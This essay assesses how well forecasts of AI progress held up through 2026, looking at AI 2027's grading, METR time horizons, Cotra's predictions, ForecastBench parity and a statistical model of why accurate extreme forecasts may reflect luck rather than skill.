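There are two figures for the time horizon because the graph released with AI 2027 had the wrong curve for the horizon's expected growth. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as that curve predicted. The graders also compared progress with a typical run of their April 2025 model, chosen from the runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, and got 1.04. The second comparison is a better test of the model, but the first is a better test of the forecast that readers saw in April 2025, and choosing the curve after seeing the outcome gives a grader too much freedom.

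The overall figure also depends on how the graders combined the items. They averaged within categories, such as computing power and revenue, and then across them, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method. Counting all 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. But seven of the 15 were about computing power, and the graders did not want one category to make up almost half the result, especially one that is only an input to AI progress. That reasoning is sensible, and the choice made their own scenario look worse, so there is no sign here that they graded themselves generously.

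The result that cast the most doubt on the scenario's later chapters was for *uplift*, the amount by which AI speeds up research on AI software. By the graders' own estimate, uplift had reached only about 17% of what the scenario predicted by then, partly because of a lower estimate of the starting point. But the explosive growth in the later chapters depends on uplift, while a company can increase its revenue or buy more chips without it.

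The graders then used the 65% figure to adjust their dates. AI 2027 has AI progress taking off during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Because the graders expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, they moved the range later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### Predictions without numbers

AI Futures Project judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on schedule. As predicted, computer-using agents struggled to find many users in 2025 while coding agents took off, and Anthropic's Claude Code had annualized revenue of more than $500 million by September. In the scenario, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, but the graders put the top US company's real lead at two months at most.

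Many of these predictions were easy or vague. The graders acknowledged that a long passage about how companies train chatbots to follow written principles was already true when they published it. The scenario predicted no new incidents as extreme as the chatbot scandals of 2023 and 2024, except ones that users provoked. In 2025 xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had asked it, and the graders could not decide whether this counted. One reader gave a B or B-minus to the prediction that companies would update their models "frequently", because nobody had defined the word.

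*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, was more generous. It found that every prediction for August had essentially come true by the end of September, one month late. Because the scenario was only five months old at the end of August, a one-month delay means that progress ran at about 0.83 times the predicted pace. The review's verdict is also hard to reconcile with SWE-bench Verified, where the best score was still below 85% at the end of the year.

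FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) found more parallels with real events a year after the scenario was published. In the scenario, a model becomes a skilled hacker as a side effect of learning to code, and the company keeps a later model to itself. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws after general improvements in coding and reasoning, and gave access to only about 40 organisations. This was about nine months earlier than in the scenario, where a company withholds a model in January 2027.

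Another of FutureSearch's parallels is weaker. In AI 2027, the government and OpenBrain push aside people who sympathise with AI safety. In early 2026, the US Defense Secretary designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused the Pentagon's terms. Both involve politics turning against safety, but the scenario's leading company is close to the government. FutureSearch's reviewer admitted that a story's accuracy is hard to measure. A reader who looks for matches in a long text will find some, and will tend to overlook passages that match nothing.

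### The August 2026 regrade

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead graded the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They found that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, depending on which items they included and how they combined them. Kokotajlo used 75% as a single figure.

Part of the rise from 65% may come from changes in the list of predictions. The graders dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified. They also dropped the predictions about computing power for late 2025, which had mostly been on schedule, so the changes did not all favour the scenario. They graded uplift inside companies separately from uplift for the public. Dropping predictions whose dates have passed makes sense for estimating current speed, but the two grades now cover different predictions, so the difference between them is a poor guide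 to how much AI progress sped up.

The largest error was about public attention to AI. The survey the graders used showed no increase, although they thought people were talking about AI much more. One reader replied that the survey deserved more trust than the impressions of people who spend their time with others interested in AI. Kokotajlo agreed that readers with no other information should trust the survey, but thought that public attention might not belong in a measure of technical progress. Removing it would have raised the measured pace.

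The scenario also has the Chinese government bringing the country's AI companies together by mid-2026, but the graders found no sign of this. They also did not think the leading US companies had reached the scenario's level of security.

A later critique, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), instead compared AI 2027 with figures that OpenAI and Google had released on how well AI does real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's task lengths were 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's.

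Most of that gap is between benchmarks and real work. Naam estimates that METR's benchmark would give the same models time horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Dividing 111 by 33 and 114 by 41 leaves a factor of about three, so AI 2027 overshot the benchmark by one to two doublings. Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic, which may be ahead of both companies. But if the internal figures are right, a forecaster could be nearly correct about the benchmark and still badly wrong about how much research AI can do alone.

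### How the authors' timelines moved

The AI 2027 team's forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, gave Lifland's median for a superhuman coder as 2030 and Nikola Jurkovic's as 2028, assuming no government or voluntary slowdown. Within weeks, Lifland revised two models in response to criticism, and their medians moved from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030. The team later found a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder and made the model's date about nine months too early.

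By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. FutureSearch reports that Kokotajlo attributed the delay to better models and to slightly slower progress than expected.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median back from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. These dates are for an *automated coder*, a somewhat weaker milestone, reached when a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. New measurements had led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4.

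Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, after being impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. That removes log₂(3), or about 1.6, doublings, which at four months each moves the forecast more than six months earlier, roughly a third of the whole change. This part of the revision came from a judgement about what the milestone requires, which no benchmark can settle directly.

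By August 2026, the medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. The three now relied mainly on uplift in coding, and their simplest model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI currently doubled engineers' speed, that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times, and that the excess over one doubled every five months:

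doublings needed = log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.2

time needed ≈ 4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This points to May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, would move the date up to November 2027. The starting point is just as uncertain, because a METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, while Anthropic's staff estimate their own at about 4.

The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, looking at internal data and interviewing staff. The Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026) gives the main result. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been gaining about 29 points a year on an index that combines many benchmarks, compared with about 15 before, so progress was about 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for around 80% of the current acceleration, which gives

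speed-up due to AI ≈ 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 was five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model forecast had given that speed-up less than a 4% chance. They all now expected a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. A company would then do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

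The evidence for such a large change is thin. METR's 95% confidence interval for the acceleration runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about benchmark difficulty gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. With AI's share held at 80%, which is itself a guess, the speed-up due to AI could be anything from about 1.1 to 2.5. METR's evidence that growth in computing power cannot explain the acceleration is also missing from the public version of its report, because Anthropic had it redacted.

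Lifland and colleagues relied on more than METR. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement, without further acceleration, gave a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Several other simple methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, though all these methods share much of their data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting.

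### FutureSearch's slower forecast

The forecasting company FutureSearch worked on the same supplement but reached a much later date for a superhuman coder. Its forecasters studied the AI 2027 models in Berkeley and adapted them. Their version gave 2032, and their overall forecast was 2033. They expected that research bottlenecks, commercial pressures on AI companies and government intervention would slow progress.

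| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Somewhat later than 2027 | 2030 | 2033 (model: 2032) |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | About mid-2030 | 2031 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | |

The 2026 entries in Kokotajlo's and Lifland's columns are dates for an automated coder, so they should be slightly earlier than dates for a superhuman coder.

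In January 2026, FutureSearch's forecast would have looked the most accurate of these, because the others had spent a year moving towards it. By April the others had moved away again, and FutureSearch had shifted its own forecast by a year towards theirs. FutureSearch's reviewer still thought the predicted obstacles were real but doubted that they would slow development much.

A forecaster's change of mind does not show that anyone was right, and it is still unknown when a superhuman coder will arrive. If one arrives in 2027, that will count heavily against FutureSearch, whose 80% range began that year and left only about a 10% chance of an earlier arrival. If none has arrived by the early 2030s, FutureSearch will have been closer than the scenario it helped inform.

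### The overshoot compared with slower forecasts

The measured pace allows a rough comparison before then. The scenario has a superhuman coder arriving 23 months after publication. Dividing those 23 months by the time another forecaster expected gives the pace, relative to the scenario, that their forecast implies. The table takes each median as the middle of its year and shows how far each forecast was from the two measured paces.

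| Forecast from April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Implied pace | If the true pace is 0.65 | If the true pace is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | March 2027 | 1 | 1.5 times too fast | 1.3 times too fast |
| Jurkovic | 2028 | 0.59 | 1.1 times too slow | 1.3 times too slow |
| Lifland | 2030 | 0.37 | 1.8 times too slow | 2.1 times too slow |
| FutureSearch | 2033 | 0.23 | 2.8 times too slow | 3.2 times too slow |

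By this measure, AI 2027 was much closer to the truth than FutureSearch, and Jurkovic was slightly closer than AI 2027. Whether Lifland was closer than AI 2027 depends on the measure. If the true pace was 0.65, Lifland's implied pace was further from it than AI 2027's as a ratio, but slightly closer as a difference. By ratio, a slower forecast is closer to the truth than a scenario that moved too fast if the forecast's implied pace is greater than the square of the true pace, which is 0.42 for a pace of 0.65 and 0.56 for a pace of 0.75.

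The comparison is somewhat unfair to the slower forecasters. Someone who expected rapid progress in 2025 and 2026 but long delays just before the milestone could have predicted the measured pace exactly and still have given a median of 2033. FutureSearch's reasons suggest that it expected at least some of its obstacles to slow progress later. The slower forecasters' predictions for individual benchmarks or revenue would be a better test.

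Even AI 2027 underestimated AI companies' revenue. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the scenario's leading company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed that by July. Respondents to AI Digest's survey also underestimated revenue for 2025.

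Todd ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts of the past 18 months, but the ranking relies partly on the authors' own estimate of 70% to 90%. On SWE-bench Verified, AI 2027 missed by 10.5 points, while a forecast of no improvement by mid-2025 would have missed by 2.5.

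## Forecasts for 2026 on the same measures

In 2026, cautious and bold forecasters made numerical forecasts for some of the same measures, which allows a more direct comparison than grading a scenario. With less than four weeks of the year left, progress has exceeded the cautious forecasts and some of the bold ones. But several of the bold forecasts did little more than extrapolate an existing trend, and METR's time horizon, which most of the forecasts were about, became much less reliable as a measure during the year.

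### The time horizon at 80% success

The LEAP survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026 asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the horizon would reach 8 hours. The table adds the growth rate that each group's forecast implies over the 8.4 months from the start of the survey to 31 December:

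implied doubling time = 8.4 months / log₂(forecast / 1.5 hours)

| Group | Median for the end of 2026 | Implied doubling time | Median date for 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | 2037 |

The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were close to the long-run trend, which METR put in January at one doubling every six to seven months. But METR noted that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months after its first paper on the measure, or one doubling every three and a half months. A panellist who assumed a doubling time of four months would have answered 6.4 hours. The panel's medians make sense only if the recent faster growth was about to end.

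The panel's later dates imply a further slowdown. At the experts' implied rate, the horizon would pass 8 hours in autumn 2027, but their median date was 2030. At the public's rate, it would pass 8 hours at the end of 2027, ten years before the public's median date. Medians from separate questions don't have to be consistent, but gaps this large suggest that many panellists expected obstacles to progress.

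On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That was above the public's median forecast and 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months left in the year. At the experts' implied rate, the horizon would grow by those 18 minutes in about a month.

The doubling from 1.5 hours to 3.1 in under three weeks doesn't measure how fast AI was improving, because Anthropic had announced the model in April and the baseline was going out of date while the panel was answering. o3 had similarly overtaken AI Digest's survey in December 2024.

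If horizons kept doubling every seven months, the long-run rate, they would grow from 3.1 hours to 6.7 hours by the end of December. If they doubled every four months, they would reach 12 hours. In either case, all three LEAP medians would be well below the actual figure, and the differences between the groups would hardly matter.

AI 2027's curve was much steeper, and it keeps steepening. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work implies 80% horizons of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. If the comparison with AI 2027 uses the same estimates, the scenario's curve put the models in question at roughly 17 to 22 hours.

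Suppose the curve reaches three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of December. In doublings, the halfway point between that and the superforecasters' 3.5 hours is

√(3.5 × 120) ≈ 20 hours

An outcome of 12 hours would then be closer to the superforecasters' forecast, even though that forecast was far too low. Naam also cites an estimate of 26.7 hours for 1 September, which would be closer to AI 2027's forecast. But this estimate is a reconstruction from models' scores on other benchmarks, and it would mean that the horizon had doubled about every five weeks since May. Either the reconstruction is too high or METR's figure for Mythos Preview was too low.

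### Measuring long tasks

METR's measurements became more fragile as models solved most of its tasks, because the few that remained determined the upper end of the curve. In March, METR (2026) explained how sensitive the results had become to analysis choices. Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of older models by less. At a doubling time of four months, 20% is more than a month of progress.

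The human times used to measure task length are uncertain too, but METR treats the length of each task as known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28% to 47%.

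The LEAP experts forecast total growth from 1.5 hours to 3.4, also a factor of 2.3. An error of this kind would affect both the baseline and the outcome, so it makes little difference to who forecast METR's numbers best. It matters more for estimating how long a task an AI can really do.

A doubling may not always represent the same amount of progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks, using a flexible curve in place of METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes, so doublings are still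 a reasonable unit for judging the 2026 forecasts. A growth rate taken from the years when models' horizons were rising from 2 to 30 minutes would be a worse guide.

By June METR's software tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on the abilities of the best models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of the hardest tasks, and it solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed. METR thought the results were consistent with a model roughly on trend, and noted that the model still occasionally misread nuanced instructions and made poor choices about what to measure in an open-ended research task.

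Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In November, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Models remained weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, but rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

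Adding longer tasks should make the year-end horizon easier to measure, but it also changes the test. A forecaster who predicted a number for the old tasks could be right about AI progress and still miss the number measured on the new ones, or be wrong about progress and match it.

### Cotra's numerical forecasts

Cotra published forecasts for 2026 in Planned Obsolescence on 14 January. The median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon by the end of the year was 24 hours, and the 20th percentile was 15 hours. At the 80th percentile, Cotra expected the horizon to be too long for METR to measure accurately, and "in reality" around 40 hours. The record at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, set by Claude Opus 4.5.

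Cotra's forecast of 24 hours was bolder than the LEAP panel's forecast three months later. Growth from 4.8 hours to 24 is 2.3 doublings, or one every five months, while the panel's experts' forecast implied one every seven. Cotra's forecast was still only slightly above the trend since 2019, which she calculated would lead to somewhat less than 20 hours. She added a few hours because recent progress might have been faster.

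Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. METR had put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally and gave more weight to the results on individual tasks. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. With ten months of progress to come, Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI would fail half the time at 24-hour tasks.

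The new guess in Planned Obsolescence was more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. That is two doublings above the January median, and the increase was mostly due to one model's result, which had a very wide margin of error. The later respondents to AI Digest's survey had also raised their forecasts sharply after o3, and those forecasts proved too high. METR found in June that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend, but this does not settle whether Cotra's new guess is also too high, because METR could not determine how far the model's abilities extended beyond the old tasks.

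Cotra also doubted that the measure still makes sense at that length. Several people can't share the job of fixing one small bug, but they can divide a month-long software project into parts, and a year-long project almost always consists of smaller ones. If AI agents can divide work in the same way, a system that reliably does 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. Its measured horizon would then grow much faster than its ability. Cotra expected this to work only partly, because planning how to divide a six-month project could itself take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team, rather than one person, would need.

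Cotra's other main benchmark forecast, for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), is easier to grade. The ECI combines the results of dozens of benchmarks into one scale, so it remains useful when a single benchmark saturates. Cotra predicted a top score of 169 by the end of 2026. At the time of the forecast, Google's Gemini 3 Pro held the record with 154, and the record had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so the prediction almost exactly matched the trend.

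OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 169 during the year, and Epoch AI's brief of 11 November gives 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In the terms used for grading AI 2027, the record had risen by 20 points where Cotra expected 15:

pace ≈ (174 − 154) / (169 − 154) ≈ 1.3

Cotra's forecast was therefore at least five points too low, which is about four months of progress at the old rate. The error can't shrink in December, because the record can't fall. The forecast scores 0.75 against a rule of no change and about zero against trend extrapolation, because it followed the trend.

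A high score on the index doesn't guarantee good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Ten tasks

Cotra also described ten tasks in January, in pairs. In each of five categories, Cotra thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing the easier task by the end of 2026 and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. Planned Obsolescence (2026) published Cotra's assessment as of 13 August:

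| Category | Easier task (about 80%) | Status | Harder task (about 20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
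| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent original game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Disputed |

AI progress exceeded the forecast most in mathematics. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the olympiad in July, and over the summer AI agents found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. Formal proof checkers confirmed these results. Several people disputed whether AI had completed the last task, telling Cotra that AI agents could not yet explain their results well enough to write the paper on their own. Cotra had been thinking mainly of the mathematics and considered the forecast "beaten in spirit".

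Progress was slowest on tasks that require dealing with other people. Cotra and the two AI models that helped with grading, Fable and OpenAI's Sol, disagreed on whether an AI had organised a child's party. Nobody knew of an AI that had organised a wedding, even though many customers would pay for that service.

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected, but the number of tasks completed by mid-August supports this less strongly. Five tasks had an 80% chance of success and five had a 20% chance, so the expected total was five by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August if successes arrived at a steady rate. A strict grader would count two, the Pokémon game and the olympiad problem, which is about 0.7 times the expected pace. A generous grader would also count the visual novel and the mathematics paper, which makes it about 1.3 times. If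 the final total is five, the probabilities will have been well calibrated, regardless of the pace in August.

People whose views Cotra respects had said that the forecasts were probably somewhat too bullish, but by August the forecasts looked about right or slightly too low. That is some evidence against the critics, but Cotra points out that the tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which also tends to make them easier for AI.

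### When AI would match the best human forecasters

Another disagreement about AI progress was over how soon AI would match the best human forecasters. On a podcast in 2025, Nate Silver predicted that it would take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two.

In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger compared the two predictions with results from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for AI forecasting. Every two weeks, AI models answer 500 yes-or-no questions about the future. Half are generated automatically from data such as share prices and inflation rates, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Because forecasters answer different questions, the researchers adjust each Brier score for the difficulty of the questions.

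In autumn 2025 the superforecasters had a score of 0.081, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101 (lower is better). The best AI score was improving by 0.016 a year, so a simple extrapolation gives

time to parity ≈ (0.101 − 0.081) / 0.016 ≈ 1.25 years

Bastani and colleagues projected parity for November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028. ForecastBench showed parity in July 2026, four months earlier than they projected. That was around the start of Cowen's range and about nine years before the start of Silver's.

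Several features of the benchmark weaken this result, unless its makers have changed them since 2025. The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, before GPT-4.5 existed, so the two had no questions in common. The researchers compared them indirectly, through other models that shared questions with one or the other. The benchmark also uses only yes-or-no questions, so it doesn't test forecasts of quantities such as benchmark scores.

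Some models also copied the market price, which they could see on one of the two leaderboards. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with that price, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave the price itself as its answer. If the market is accurate, a model can score well this way without forecasting anything. But copying doesn't explain all the progress, because models without access to prices were improving on the market questions more than twice as fast, by 0.036 a year compared with 0.015. The models also worked from simple prompts without access to the news, which probably lowered their scores.

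Humans were slightly ahead of AI in Metaculus contests in the summer of 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimates that the best AI systems, including those with software built specially for forecasting, had a rating of about 31 in July, compared with 36 for Metaculus's professional forecasters. At a gain of 0.9 points a month, AI would match the professionals in about six months, which is still within Cowen's range.

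Humans took the first two places in the spring Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Luck strongly influences such results. Partway through the summer Cup, only two of the humans from the spring's top ten had repeated their success, and one of Preseen's bots was in 40th place. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best humans and the best bots are too close to tell apart, though bots may be slightly better in finance and humans in everything else.

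Even with these reservations, Cowen was far closer than Silver. But Cowen's answer also matched the trend, and people who extrapolate such trends had long expected AI to overtake the best forecasters in 2026 or 2027. Silver's long record as a forecaster did not help him on this question. This was one disagreement between two people, so it is weak evidence about bold and cautious forecasters in general.

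A more cautious prediction has not yet been disproved. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI would not *meaningfully outperform* trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits how well anyone can do and skilled people are already near that limit. They would expect parity. If AI keeps improving at the same rate after matching trained humans, their prediction will look wrong within a year or two. If it stops there, both they and Cowen will have been right.

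### Still open on 5 December

| Measure | Forecasts for 2026 | Latest evidence | Closest so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon | LEAP: 3 to 3.5 hours; AI 2027: far longer | 3.1 hours in May, with stronger models since | Superforecasters within LEAP; open between them and AI 2027 |
| 50% time horizon | Cotra: 24 hours, later more than 100 | About 12 hours in February, with stronger models since | Open |
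| Epoch Capabilities Index | Cotra: 169 | 174 | Cotra, level with the trend |
| Ten tasks | Cotra: about five done | Two to four by August | Open |
| Annualised AI revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion; Cotra: $110 billion | $100 billion by July | Cotra |
| AI matching top forecasters | Cowen: one to two years; Silver: 10 to 15 | Parity or close to it | Cowen |

The superforecasters' revenue forecast covers OpenAI and Anthropic, while Cotra's also includes xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July, so both forecasts will be too low unless revenue stalls in the second half of the year. Cotra gave a 20% chance to revenue above $300 billion.

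Cotra's forecasts about public opinion also remain open. She predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem in December, up from 1% a year earlier. She also predicted that optimists about AI would outnumber pessimists by four percentage points, about the same as before.

Cotra's most extreme forecast about a research milestone also resolves at the end of the year, but the outcome won't be very informative. In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. Some other forecasters thought this a bit high, including people Cotra considers more bullish about AI in general. Lifland and colleagues, who are among the most bullish, expect a superhuman AI researcher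 in 2027.

If the milestone doesn't arrive by 31 December, someone who gave it 2% will have done better than Cotra by a likelihood ratio of only 0.98 / 0.90, or about 1.09. If it does arrive, Cotra will have done better by a ratio of 0.10 / 0.02, or 5.

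## Why one accurate extreme forecast may not show skill

Bold forecasters have been more accurate than measured ones on several AI benchmarks, and a few have been strikingly right. The third premise of the argument from track record, that such accuracy shows skill, may not hold, because people who constantly make extreme forecasts will also be right now and then. Research on economic forecasters suggests that a single spectacular success is more likely to come from someone like this than from a good forecaster.

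### Success as a sign of poor judgement

Jerker Denrell of Warwick Business School and Christina Fang of New York University argued from a formal model in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that one accurate extreme forecast may not show skill. Extreme outcomes are rare, so forecasters who take account of everything they know will rarely predict one. In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang explains that those who do are more often people who overreact to signals. Poor forecasters are therefore overrepresented among the people who correctly predict an extreme outcome.

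Denrell and Fang compared the model with the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters. According to Warwick Business School, they used three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation. Denrell (2013) reports in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that the analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of unusual events (six) had the worst overall record. This analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5%, compared with an average of 17.4% for the others. The most accurate analysts overall stayed closest to conventional wisdom.

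Sung Won Sohn's forecast was the closest to the outcome in the last period of the data. Sohn was one of the few who had expected high inflation, and attributed that expectation to a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

Similarly, in two laboratory experiments, people who made wild predictions that came true were on average the worst predictors, though others remembered them for their correct predictions. Denrell thinks personality explains much of this, especially a tolerance for risk and for disagreeing with others. The economists in the survey had no incentive to be optimistic, whereas television pundits need an audience. Many people who forecast AI in public also need readers or investors, so they may have more reason than the economists to make bold claims.

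A writer on the investment blog Daily Speculations criticised the study for using only three years of data, from mid-2002 to mid-2005, and for its unusual measure of success. Denrell and Fang counted a forecast as a correct extreme call if both it and the outcome were more than 20% away from the average prediction. The share of such calls in a person's forecasts correlated at 0.53 with their average error. The critic objected that this correlation is almost automatic, because anyone who often forecasts far from the average will make both more correct extreme calls and bigger errors.

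The objection is largely right, but it doesn't make hits good evidence of skill. If the number of hits mostly reflects the number of attempts, an observer who counts only hits will pick out the people who made the most attempts. The correlation cannot show whether, among people who made equally many extreme forecasts, those with more hits were worse forecasters. Testing that would require each person's *hit rate*, the number of correct extreme forecasts divided by the total number they made.

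The 20% threshold also covers some fairly ordinary events. US short-term interest rates were close to 1% for part of this period, and 20% of 1% is only 0.2 percentage points. The jump in AI systems' scores on the MATH benchmark, from 6.9% to 50.3% in a year, was a much larger surprise.

### A worked example

A small model shows how a worse forecaster can look better. Suppose the outcomes of many questions follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Before each outcome y, every forecaster gets a signal

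s = y + e

where e is random noise, also with a variance of 1. Half of the variation in the signals is noise, so a signal of 3 comes with an outcome of 1.5 on average. A careful forecaster knows this and halves the signal. An overreactor repeats it. Their errors are

careful: s/2 − y = (e − y)/2, with a mean square of (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5

overreactor: s − y = e, with a mean square of 1

The overreactor is twice as bad by this measure. But suppose the outcome is 2.5, a level exceeded in about one question in 160. The overreactor's forecasts then centre on 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1, while the careful forecaster's centre on 1.25 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The overreactor therefore has a 0.69 chance of having forecast more than 2, compared with 0.07 for the careful forecaster.

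A group of 55 forecasters, the same number as in the Wall Street Journal survey, might include 10 overreactors and 45 careful forecasters. If the outcome is 2.5, about seven of the overreactors and three of the careful forecasters will have forecast more than 2. Overreactors would then make up 18% of the group but about 70% of those who predicted the extreme event.

More hits of this kind make it more likely that the forecaster is an overreactor. Each one multiplies the odds by about ten, so two multiply them by about a hundred. Denrell likewise argues that even two successful bold predictions by a real forecaster are more likely to be a fluke than a sign of competence.

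### Bold because better informed

That conclusion depends on who is in the group. In the model so far, everyone has equally poor information, so nobody can have a good reason for an extreme forecast. We now add a well-informed forecaster whose signal has a noise variance of only 0.1. Their best forecast is the signal divided by 1.1, which is close to the signal itself. The table shows each forecaster's expected results over 10,000 questions, about 228 of which have outcomes above 2.

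| | Careful | Overreactor | Well informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.5 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Forecasts above 2 | 23 | 786 | 180 |
| Those with an outcome above 2 | 14 | 144 | 142 |
| Hit rate | 61% | 18% | 79% |

The overreactor and the well-informed forecaster have almost the same number of hits, although the well-informed forecaster is eleven times as accurate by mean squared error. Someone who sees only the hits cannot tell them apart. Counting false alarms makes the difference clear, since the overreactor has 642 and the well-informed forecaster has 38.

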